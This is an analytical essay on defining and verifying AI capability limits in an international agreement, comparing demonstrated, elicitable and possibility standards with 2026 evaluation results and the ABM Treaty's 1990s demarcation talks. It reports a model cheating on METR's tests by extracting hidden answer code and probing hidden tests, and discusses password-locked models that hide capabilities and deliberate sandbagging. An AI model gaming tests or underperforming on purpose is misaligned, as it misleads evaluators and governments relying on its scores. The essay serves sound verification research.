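# Which capability standard rival states could verify and accept in an AI agreement

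## What are the three ways to define a capability limit?

A capability limit imposes duties or prohibitions on AI systems that can do something dangerous, such as break into protected computer networks or help design a pathogen. A government can set one for its own companies, or two rival governments can agree to one that binds them both. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest reading their survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, as an answer to how the United States and China would check each other's compliance with a bilateral AI agreement.

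A limit on what an AI model can do is harder to define than a limit on hardware. If an agreement caps the number of advanced chips in a data center, inspectors can visit and count them, but they can't count a capability. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, and nobody can yet tell everything the model can do by reading them. Testers have to give it tasks, and the results depend on how they ask, what tools they supply and how long they keep trying. Two competent laboratories can test the same model and honestly report different scores. If an agreement merely banned "models capable of X", the parties would argue over what "capable" means, and the side accused of a breach could always produce a test that its model had failed.

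Drafters can define a capability limit in three ways. Under a demonstrated standard, a model exceeds the limit when someone has observed it performing at the prohibited level. Under an elicitable standard, it exceeds the limit when a tester using agreed methods and effort could get it to perform at that level. Under a possibility standard, it exceeds the limit if any method could do so, including one not yet invented.

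### Models, harnesses and capabilities

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, has a mathematical function at its core. The function takes a list of text fragments and scores every fragment that might come next. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify the model with this function. They treat everything around it, including the rule that picks a fragment from the scores, the wording of the prompt, and any filters or tools, as "background conditions". On their account, a model stays the same when someone adds new software around it. But they call the boundary largely conventional and allow that very complex surrounding software may amount to a new model.

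In an agreement, a limit on the bare model covers every product that anyone later builds on that model, while a limit on the model together with its software makes each new product a new system to declare and test.

A model's harness is the surrounding software that lets it act. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a harness as the system that processes inputs, manages the model's use of tools and returns results, and notes that a test of an AI agent measures the harness and model together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop, and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. An agreement would have little reason to separate the two, since both are outside the model and can change its score.

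"Capability" is harder to define. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners work with a simple idea: a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which it does the task reliably. Reliability matters because a program that printed random fragments would eventually print the correct answer to any question, but nobody would say it knew the answer. Harding and Sharadin add that success must not be a coincidence. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will correctly answer "23 + 34", but this doesn't show that it can add. They propose to detect such cases by changing the question in ways that should alter the answer (replacing 23 with 24) and in ways that should not (replacing "+" with "plus"), then checking whether the output changes only when it should.

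Engineers prefer a numerical definition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when the model's average score, taken over a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin look for the best conditions, while the engineers' definition averages over many. A model that solves intrusion tasks under only one style of prompt in twenty has the capability by Harding and Sharadin's definition but probably lacks it by the engineers' definition. When the worry is deliberate misuse, the best case is the better guide, because an attacker chooses the prompt.

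### Elicitation and its gap

Elicitation means finding those favorable conditions through prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated attempts or further training. With repeated attempts alone, an agent that succeeds on one try in ten has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model exhibits a capability when it does the task well across representative inputs. It possesses the capability if it would exhibit it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For example, asking a model to translate French words as a professional would is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. A capability the model possesses is hidden from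 any party that does not know such a prompt. The researchers built models with hidden capabilities, which performed well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test brought out and what better elicitation would bring out. This gap can be large. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) report in *Frontier Lag* that the evaluation organization METR found bigger differences between elicitation methods than between model versions on certain tasks. They conclude that a capability claim that omits the elicitation conditions describes only a testing set-up.

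A model that succeeds in a sound test has the capability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the tester may not have found how to elicit it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a developer's evaluation a lower bound on what its model can do, and asks developers to publish it as one, along with the test conditions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. The three standards differ in how they treat capabilities that nobody has yet shown. One excludes them, another requires a search for them up to an agreed point, and another holds the state responsible for all of them.

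### The three standards stated formally

S(m, e, b) is the score of model m when a tester uses method e and budget b. The method includes the prompts, the harness and any further training. The budget covers computing, staff time and the number of attempts. T is the capability line, the score at which the agreement's duties begin. S is an average over many tasks and runs, so that one lucky run does not count as crossing T.

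Two sets of tests are also necessary. R(m) contains every combination of method and budget under which someone has tested m and recorded the score. A contains the combinations that the parties have agreed to use. Model m is then over the line in these cases:

- Demonstrated: the highest S(m, e, b) in R(m) is at least T.
- Elicitable: the highest S(m, e, b) in A is at least T, whether or not anyone has yet run the test that reaches it.
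- Possibility: the highest S(m, e, b) over all methods and budgets is at least T.

Any breach of the demonstrated or the elicitable standard also breaches the possibility standard, because every recorded test and every agreed test is a possible test. But either the demonstrated or the elicitable standard can be breached without the other. A researcher with a better harness or more money might record a score above T that no agreed method would reach. Or an agreed method might be able to reach T, but nobody has run it. The two standards are guaranteed to give the same result only if the recorded tests are exactly the agreed ones.

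The definitions can give very different verdicts on the same model. Suppose the limit is 60 percent on a set of network-intrusion tasks, and the developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, has recorded a best score of 48 percent using ordinary prompts and a basic harness. The negotiators are considering two testing protocols, one of which allows fine-tuning, meaning that testers can train the model further on sample solutions. A year after the agreement is signed, an independent researcher publishes a score of 63 percent for the unchanged model, using a new harness that neither protocol includes.

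| Standard applied to Heron | Best score | Verdict at a line of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated, at signature | 48 | Compliant |
| Demonstrated, a year later | 63 | Breach |
| Elicitable, protocol without fine-tuning | 57 | Compliant |
| Elicitable, protocol with fine-tuning | 66 | Breach |
| Possibility | 81, a figure nobody knows | Breach |

When the agreement is signed, Heron's elicitation gap is 18 points measured against the stronger protocol and 33 against the best possible elicitation. Under the demonstrated standard, Heron's legal status depends on the history of testing, so the developer's government is in breach as soon as the researcher publishes. Under the elicitable standard, it depends on what the negotiators wrote into A. Under the possibility standard, Heron was in breach from the day its training ended, though neither government could have known.

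There is no natural level of effort to include in A. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes the amount of enhancement that a motivated bad actor would carry out, but acknowledges that further improvement is always possible and that the right amount remains an open question. Companies' own rules also leave the amount unspecified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's promise to match its elicitation to the resources of likely attackers, and asks for missing details such as how much computing the fine-tuning would use.

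The possibility standard has its own problem of definition. Enough further training can turn a weak model into a strong one, so if "all methods" is read literally, almost any model would exceed almost any limit. Drafters would have to distinguish eliciting a skill the model already has from teaching it a new one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training. But fine-tuning can do either, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that when it restores a behavior that safety training had suppressed, observers cannot always tell whether it uncovered the old skill or taught it again.

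### Verifiable and acceptable

A clear definition of a capability limit is useful between rivals only if the standard it sets is both verifiable and acceptable. A standard is verifiable if a party that distrusts the other can check compliance with it. It is acceptable if each party would prefer it to no agreement.

Scher and Thiergart define verification as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification in this sense need not prove compliance. They have in mind well-resourced states that try to defeat the checks, which is a harsher setting than a company's test of its own product. They name three difficulties in evaluating a rival's model: making sure the right model is being tested, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the evaluation effective. Better hardware could help with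 the first two. They are less hopeful about the third because the science of evaluation is young, and evaluators may still be unable to assess many important properties even after engineers have solved the security problems.

Acceptability depends partly on verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that even after a severe scare, states might cooperate only if they could verify each other's compliance. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) puts more weight on shared interest. It describes the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a "trust dilemma", in which no state would gain from building such a system if it could trust, even to a limited extent, that the others were not building one. That reasoning applies less well to a limit on hacking ability, for example, which a state may want whatever its rival does. A state could be tempted to break such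 a limit even if it fully trusted its rivals to comply, so the agreement would have to rely more on verification.

The two demands can also conflict. Unlimited access to a rival's model would make almost any standard easier to check, but few governments would grant it. A standard that requires no access might be signed quickly but give neither side any reason to believe the other is complying. Testing can also expose the tester's secrets. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

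### Missed breaches and false alarms

A check can miss a breach by clearing a model that is over the limit, or raise a false alarm by flagging one that is under it. Whether a result is an error depends on the standard. If an inspector reads the developer's report on Heron at signature, sees 48 and clears the model, the clearance is correct under the demonstrated standard but a missed breach under the elicitable standard with fine-tuning.

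The causes of these errors differ too. Under a demonstrated standard, a miss typically happens because somebody concealed a test result. Under an elicitable standard, it typically happens because the testers failed to bring out a capability, either through lack of skill or because the model or its developer held it back. Faulty tests also cause misses. Anthropic's guide warns that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. False alarms can come from memorized answers. Harding and Sharadin cite an evaluation which found that GPT-4 had largely memorized a public set of cause-and-effect questions, so a high score on them was poor evidence of causal reasoning.

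Under a possibility standard the notion of a false alarm almost dissolves, because the accused state can never show that no method exists.

Testers can change the score at which they flag a model, but a change that reduces missed breaches increases false flags, and vice versa. In an invented example, one model in ten is in breach, and the check misses 30 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant models. A clean result then lowers the chance of a breach from 10 percent to about 3, and roughly four flags in ten fall on a compliant model. If the testers lower the flagging score until they miss only 10 percent of breaches, and wrong flags rise to 20 percent of compliant models, a clean result leaves about a 1 percent chance of a breach, but two flags in three are false. A government that expects to face mostly false accusations has a reason not to sign, even if it badly wants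 to catch its rival.

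## How much does a test score depend on who runs the test?

Heron is fictional, but in 2026 testers found gaps as wide as Heron's in real models. Two testers can get different scores from the same model for three reasons. They may spend different amounts of effort, which is the budget b in S(m, e, b). They may differ in skill, meaning how well they choose the method e, including the harness's settings. Or they may score the same behavior by different rules, which changes S itself.

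### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests, published two scores for OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3. The test is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and they score well if they use few moves compared with a human. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best result as 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

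The harnesses differed in what information the model could carry forward. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

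| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a treaty had set its capability line at 80 percent, every Standard run would fall below it and every Adapter run above it. Changing the reasoning setting moved the Standard score by as much as 45 points but never across the line, whereas switching harnesses moved the score across it at every setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning switched off in the Adapter harness beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard one by 34 points. The better result came from knowing which settings suited the model, not from spending more. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, and the 62.7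 percent run cost about $26,000.

OpenAI had found this out two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise at how badly Sol played. OpenAI's staff examined the attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to keep working out each game again. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI knew what to change because it trains and sells its models with both settings on. An outside tester could easily have taken 13.3 percent for the limit of Sol's ability.

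OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support OpenAI's explanation. Negotiators can't tell from this case how large the gap would be for a dangerous skill. An agent that can save files as it works has other ways to remember, so the same fault in a harness might lower its score less on a hacking task than on a puzzle game.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and now publishes both scores. That is sensible for ranking models but less suitable for a limit on dangerous capability, where what matters is the most an attacker could get a model to do. Readers also confuse the two scores. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness the models were 55 points apart rather than 92.

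### Three time horizons from the same runs

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it from more than 100 software tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it revealed information about the hidden tests by planting code in its intermediate submissions.

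METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it scored those runs. If METR counted them as failures, which is its normal rule, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. If it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, and if it counted them as successes, it was more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

A treaty limit of 24 hours would put Sol in compliance under METR's normal rule and in breach under either alternative. Even the result under the normal rule could be disputed, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks and produced a much wider interval, from 13 to 11,400 hours.

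How testers should score a stolen answer depends on what the agreement limits. If it limits the ability to carry out long software projects, METR's normal rule of counting a stolen answer as a failure makes sense, because the model has not shown that ability. If it limits the ability to break into computer systems, stealing the answer is closer to the prohibited act, and a tester who marks it as a failure loses relevant evidence. Two testers using the same rule could still record different numbers of violations, since METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of tasks also affect how often a model cheats.

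Scoring rules matter even when nobody cheats. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers to a task and gave credit if any was right. Most of these researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most of their benchmarks. The drop was largest on a set of medical questions, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. On one set of programming tasks, the scoring rule made no difference because models that found a correct answer kept it.

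On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, a larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told that an answer was wrong and 8.3 when they weren't. Which condition is more realistic depends on the threat. An intruder usually learns at once whether an attack has worked, but someone designing a pathogen might wait weeks for a laboratory result.

### What more effort buys

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The scoring leaves almost no room for argument because a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI, the research organization where Adamczewski works, gave five models one attempt at each problem with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems, and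 the other four models solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups, and its total rose to five solutions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, and states that Astra's official score is still 3 percent. For a capability limit, this means that Astra has demonstrated five solutions but would be credited with two under an elicitable standard that used the $300 protocol.

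Repetition accounts for part of the difference. Astra solved one of the five problems in all six attempts and another in all four, but it solved two others in only one attempt out of three. A tester who tried either of those two only once would probably have recorded a failure. Epoch changed the budget and the set-up as well as the number of attempts, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The extra effort did not help on 56 of the remaining problems. Epoch completed 172 attempts at them, between two and five on each, and Astra solved none of the problems.

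The budget was also hard to apply. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch's software calculated costs at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 went on to between $545 and $572. In the same run, Astra disproved a third conjecture at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and left this solution out of the score, which would have been three at the original rates.

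For dangerous capabilities, the best evidence on effort comes from AISI's tests of hacking skill. Testers usually measure effort in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI and the security company Irregular each gave models much larger token budgets than usual on their private collections of hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that for about 8 percent of its tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI suggests that a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, which could put it over a capability threshold. A state could afford such tests, since an average run at the larger budget cost about $10 and the most expensive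 cost less than $60, although the total grows as testers repeat many tasks many times.

A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon, here at an 80 percent success rate. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one, because the longest task AISI has described in this collection takes a person 12 hours. The direction of the effect is easier to trust, because AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a person needs, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's. A tight budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

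The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. Over the past year, AISI's trend in hacking horizons was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder reports a doubling time of 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million. Governments that tested with small budgets would overestimate how long they had before models reached an agreed threshold.

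Outside hacking, the results are mixed. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets testers typically use with much larger ones and averaged the gains over six models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
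| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Models varied widely around the two large averages, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Gains on the two programming benchmarks were small because testers already use generous budgets for them; AISI reports that scores rose about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Gains on HealthBench were small because every model had stopped improving within the usual small budget. AISI thinks extra effort helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If so, a budget that is adequate for testing medical knowledge could be far too small for testing hacking.

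### How often do published tests state their conditions?

A reader can correct for differences in effort and skill only if the testers say what they did. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models and obtained the full text of about a quarter of them. Of the full texts, 72 percent described the prompting strategy. Only 21 percent of papers on models with a reasoning mode mentioned whether it was on, and fewer than 6 percent of papers on models that can use tools mentioned whether the model had any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2 percent) reported every setting that applied to their model. In 2026, the share was 3 percent. Fewer than one paper in five gave the date of the test.

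Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract this information, and the papers they studied come from fields such as medicine, law and education, not from government laboratories that test for dangerous skills. An unreported setting also doesn't make a result wrong. But a demonstrated standard depends on the record of past tests. If most of that record resembles the academic literature, the parties can't repeat the tests behind it, so when a new score is higher than an old one, they can't tell whether the model or the tester has improved.

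### Will better models make the tester matter less?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that make a finished model do more, such as teaching it to use a web browser or asking it to reason step by step. They estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques it was more than five times the original amount, and for some more than twenty. Any fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. The researchers ran no experiments, had little confidence in the individual estimates, and left open how the gains would change as models grew.

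Current reasoning models use some of these techniques without being asked, such as working step by step. This may shrink the elicitation gap until any competent tester gets about the same result, and some evidence points that way. In the Adapter harness, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent whatever its reasoning setting. Adamczewski and Bloom equipped their agent with helpers, long-term memory and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but an earlier test on similar problems had found that such additions made no difference compared with a basic agent. Two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved the longest of AISI's narrow hacking tasks nearly every time, even with the small budget of 2.5 million tokens.

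By contrast, AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from additional tokens. One recent model's hacking horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours as its token budget grew. Using the same harness and prompts for three generations of models from two companies, McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. AISI also found that an early version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in a long simulated attack. McFadyen and colleagues found that a later version leveled off before that point, after completing most of the attack.

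In the ARC-AGI-3 results at maximum reasoning effort, the better memory settings seem to have widened the gap between Sol and Astra in points but narrowed it as a ratio. Sol gained 25 points, nearly tripling its score, while Astra gained 36, raising its score by little more than half. However, the two comparisons used different sets of games.

These findings fit together if the gap closes on tasks a model has mastered and reopens on harder ones. It takes little skill to show that a model can do something it does nearly every time. But disputes under an agreement would concern models close to the capability line, which succeed on only some attempts, and for those models the tester still matters a great deal. The objection is stronger about the kind of help a model needs. Clever prompts seem to matter less than they did in 2023, and memory and budget more. That would help negotiators, who can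 specify a budget much more precisely than a clever prompt.

### What negotiators could fix in advance

Effort is the easiest of the three to write into a treaty. The treaty could set the number of tokens, attempts and hours allowed for each task. It should not set the budget in dollars, because a developer could then change the test by changing its prices.

Any fixed token budget would go out of date as models learned to use more tokens. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether a model's results have stopped improving. The parties could adopt a similar rule and keep raising the budget until the score levels off. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point to the score. By that measure, all ten models they examined on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50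 million tokens. The rule would therefore need an upper limit on the budget, which the parties would have to negotiate.

The states could also agree in advance on most scoring rules, such as how many answers a model may submit, whether it is told that an answer was wrong, and whether one success is enough. Cheating is harder to define in advance because models find exploits that nobody foresaw. The treaty could state how to score a run in which the model cheated, but someone would still have to read the record of each suspicious run and decide whether it had.

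The parties can't fix skill in the same way. If they named a harness, any competent tester could reproduce the results, but those results could still understate what a model can do. ARC Prize's Standard harness was open to inspection and the same for everyone, yet Astra scored below a line on it that the model could easily exceed. The parties could instead require each developer's recommended settings, which works if the developer wants a high score, as OpenAI did. A developer that wants a low score could recommend bad settings. And if one country's testers are better than the other's, identical instructions won't guarantee equally thorough tests.

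Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin below the capability level that people consider dangerous. A buffer allows for skill that the testers lack, but its size is a guess. With the line at 80 percent, a 20-point buffer would start the measures at 60 percent. Astra's Standard run at maximum reasoning, which scored 62.7 percent, would have triggered them, but the run at the next setting down, which scored 59.3 percent, would not. A buffer wide enough to catch the 17.5 percent run would also catch Sol, which scored 38.3 percent with its developer's preferred settings.

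## What happened when missile and nuclear treaties faced the same choice?

A similar buffer divided American and Russian negotiators in the 1990s. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited defenses against long-range nuclear missiles but not against shorter-range ones, and it didn't define the boundary between the two. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to classify a defense by what it had demonstrated in tests, with a margin below the speed of a long-range missile. Russia wanted to count anything a defense could do, even if tests had never demonstrated it.

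### Two promises in one article

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed each country to protect two areas, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors in each. An interceptor is a missile that destroys another missile in flight. Each country stayed almost undefended, so the other could still retaliate, which removed one reason to build more missiles.

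American negotiators feared that the Soviet Union would get around these limits by improving its anti-aircraft missiles, which it had at many sites. In Article VI, each country therefore promised not to give weapons other than ABM systems "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" (strategic here means long-range) and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The first promise resembles a possibility standard, since a country could break it without running a test, and the second is a demonstrated standard.

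The treaty defined neither phrase. Faggioli (1996), a US Army colonel, blames Soviet resistance in *Twixt Scilla and Charybdis*. Faggioli recounts that Soviet negotiators called upgrading anti-aircraft missiles a hypothetical problem, and that one remarked that even an automatic rifle could very occasionally shoot down an airplane. The Americans got their ban on upgrades, but it contained no numbers.

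The promise about testing was easier to verify. The treaty provided for no inspections. Each country relied on "national technical means", such as satellites and radars that observe the other from outside its territory. Each also agreed not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal anything from them. These methods could detect a test but not an unused capability. In 1973 and 1974, for example, American intelligence saw signs that the Soviet Union was using the radar of an anti-aircraft system, the SA-5, to track strategic missiles during their test flights. The United States raised this in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the treaty had set up for such questions, and the activity stopped.

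In 1978 the two governments defined testing in an ABM mode in the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*. If an ABM radar guided an interceptor against a strategic missile, the flight counted as such a test whether the interceptor hit or missed. A radar's ordinary work did not count merely because a strategic missile crossed its field of view. The rule depended on what a country attempted rather than how well the weapon performed, so neither country could escape it by missing on purpose. The equivalent for an AI model would be a rule that applied as soon as someone gave the model a prohibited task, whatever it scored, so the developer would gain nothing from sandbagging.

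### A line at 5 kilometers per second

The United States was already developing better defenses against theater missiles, which are meant for use within a region, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War. The attacks renewed American interest in advanced versions of these defenses. The one furthest along was Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), a mobile, land-based system. The ABM Treaty banned all mobile ABM systems, so THAAD would be illegal if it counted as one.

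Under the old understanding of "strategic," a defense against theater missiles could count as a defense against strategic ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) traces the problem to a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometers, which a 1972 arms agreement had counted as strategic. By the 1990s the United States and Russia had retired their short-range submarine missiles, but China had a theater missile, the CSS-2, with a range of 3,500 kilometers. By the 1972 standard, a defense against the CSS-2 would have been a defense against a strategic missile.

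The United States proposed that a defense should count as an ABM system only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometers per second. The CSS-2 reaches about that speed, and modern strategic missiles reach at least 7. Payne, Blagovolin and colleagues (1994) made the case for this line in *Proliferation, Potential TMD Roles, Demarcation and ABM Treaty Compatibility*, a study funded by the Pentagon's missile defense office. They argued that each country could verify the margin of 2 kilometers per second from outside, and that a demonstrated standard suited a treaty without inspections. Faggioli added that if "capabilities" stayed undefined, each country would judge its own weapons by its own assumptions.

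Russia rejected the demonstrated standard because American defenses might be able to stop its missiles without being tested against them. It proposed limits on the interceptor as well as the target, so that a fast interceptor would count as an ABM weapon even if it had been fired only at slow targets.

| Issue | American proposal, 1993 | Russian demands | Agreed terms, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest target in tests | 5 km/s | 3 km/s at first | 5 km/s |
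| Speed of the interceptor | No limit | 3 km/s | No limit, but different rules above 3 km/s |
| Capability never shown in a test | Does not count | Counts | Does not count for slower interceptors; each country judges its own faster ones |
| Number and location of defenses | No limit | Tied to the size of the threat | General principles only |
| Theater interceptors based in space | Not covered | Banned | Banned |

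Interceptor speed is a design feature that limits what the weapon can reach, and outsiders can measure it during a test flight. It doesn't show what the weapon has hit, and it only partly shows what the weapon could hit. Russia was asking for a substitute measure that would catch some untested capabilities and that outsiders could still observe.

### Could THAAD stop a strategic missile?

In *Highly Capable Theater Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* (1994), physicists Gronlund, Lewis and colleagues calculated THAAD's "footprint", the area on the ground that it could protect, against both theater and strategic missiles. They concluded that a defense able to stop modern theater missiles would almost certainly have significant capability against strategic ones. As the Congressional Research Service summarizes this argument, an interceptor's performance declines gradually as targets get faster,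 with no sudden cutoff at 5 kilometers per second. If a radar detects a warhead 500 kilometers away, the defense has 100 seconds to respond when the warhead travels at 5 kilometers per second and about 71 seconds when it travels at 7. The defense can still protect some area against the faster warhead, though a smaller one.

Faggioli replied that a footprint shows how far an interceptor can reach, not whether it will hit. The calculation left out Russia's ability to use decoys, jam the radar or send many warheads at once. Faggioli also quoted earlier work by Theodore Postol, one of the physicists, on how hard it is to hit even a slow missile and how easily decoys defeat a defense. Payne and colleagues thought THAAD had "little or no capability to defend itself" against a modern strategic missile, let alone the whole United States, but acknowledged that it had a footprint against some modern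 systems. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), testimony from Congress's auditors, also recorded the concern that a THAAD able to counter newer theater missiles would have some strategic capability.

Much of this dispute was about what "capability" meant. The physicists asked what one interceptor could do against one warhead in favorable conditions, while defenders of THAAD asked whether it could protect a country from a determined attack. Harding and Sharadin's definition of an AI capability differs from the engineers' in the same way, because one is based on performance in the best conditions and the other on average performance. The treaty's wording favored the physicists, since it prohibited giving even a single interceptor the capability to counter a strategic missile. But the defense would endanger Russia's nuclear deterrent only if it worked on a large scale.

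The answer also depended on equipment outside the interceptor. Payne and colleagues agreed that better radars or information from sensors in space would improve any theater defense, though they argued that the American systems would still depend on their own vulnerable radars. An interceptor's sensors are like an AI model's harness, because either can be upgraded without changing the interceptor or model being tested. Russia tried to ban space-based sensors for theater defenses, but the United States refused.

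The United States could have reduced the disagreement by testing THAAD against a target moving at 7 kilometers per second, which would have shown both governments something about its strategic capability. But under the American proposal, that test would have made THAAD count as an ABM system. When a demonstrated standard works by limiting tests, it also prevents the parties from finding out how much capability it fails to count.

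### The compromise of 1997

In 1994 the United States offered to accept Russia's limit of 3 kilometers per second for land-based interceptors if it could test faster ones for the navy and air force. Russia did not agree, and the talks stopped early in 1995, when a new Republican majority in Congress objected to them. In May 1995 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that theater defenses must not pose a "realistic threat" to the other country's strategic forces. This wording helped the United States, because Russia could no longer object to a defense over a theoretical capability alone. The governments settled terms for slower interceptors later that year, but did not settle terms for faster ones until the Helsinki summit in March 1997.

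The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covers interceptors that fly no faster than 3 kilometers per second. If a country tests such a system only against targets with speeds up to 5 kilometers per second and ranges up to 3,500 kilometers, the parties treat it as having no strategic capability, whether or not they believe it has none. To stop a country from relabeling its weapons, they also agreed that a missile tested "even once" against a ballistic target would count as an interceptor in all its launches.

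The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) sets the same limits on targets for faster interceptors but does not automatically clear those interceptors. Each country had to judge whether its own system complied with the ABM Treaty, and to discuss any concerns the other raised. The governments soon interpreted this differently. American officials insisted that Russia had no veto, while some Russian observers thought both countries had to agree before the United States could deploy a fast system.

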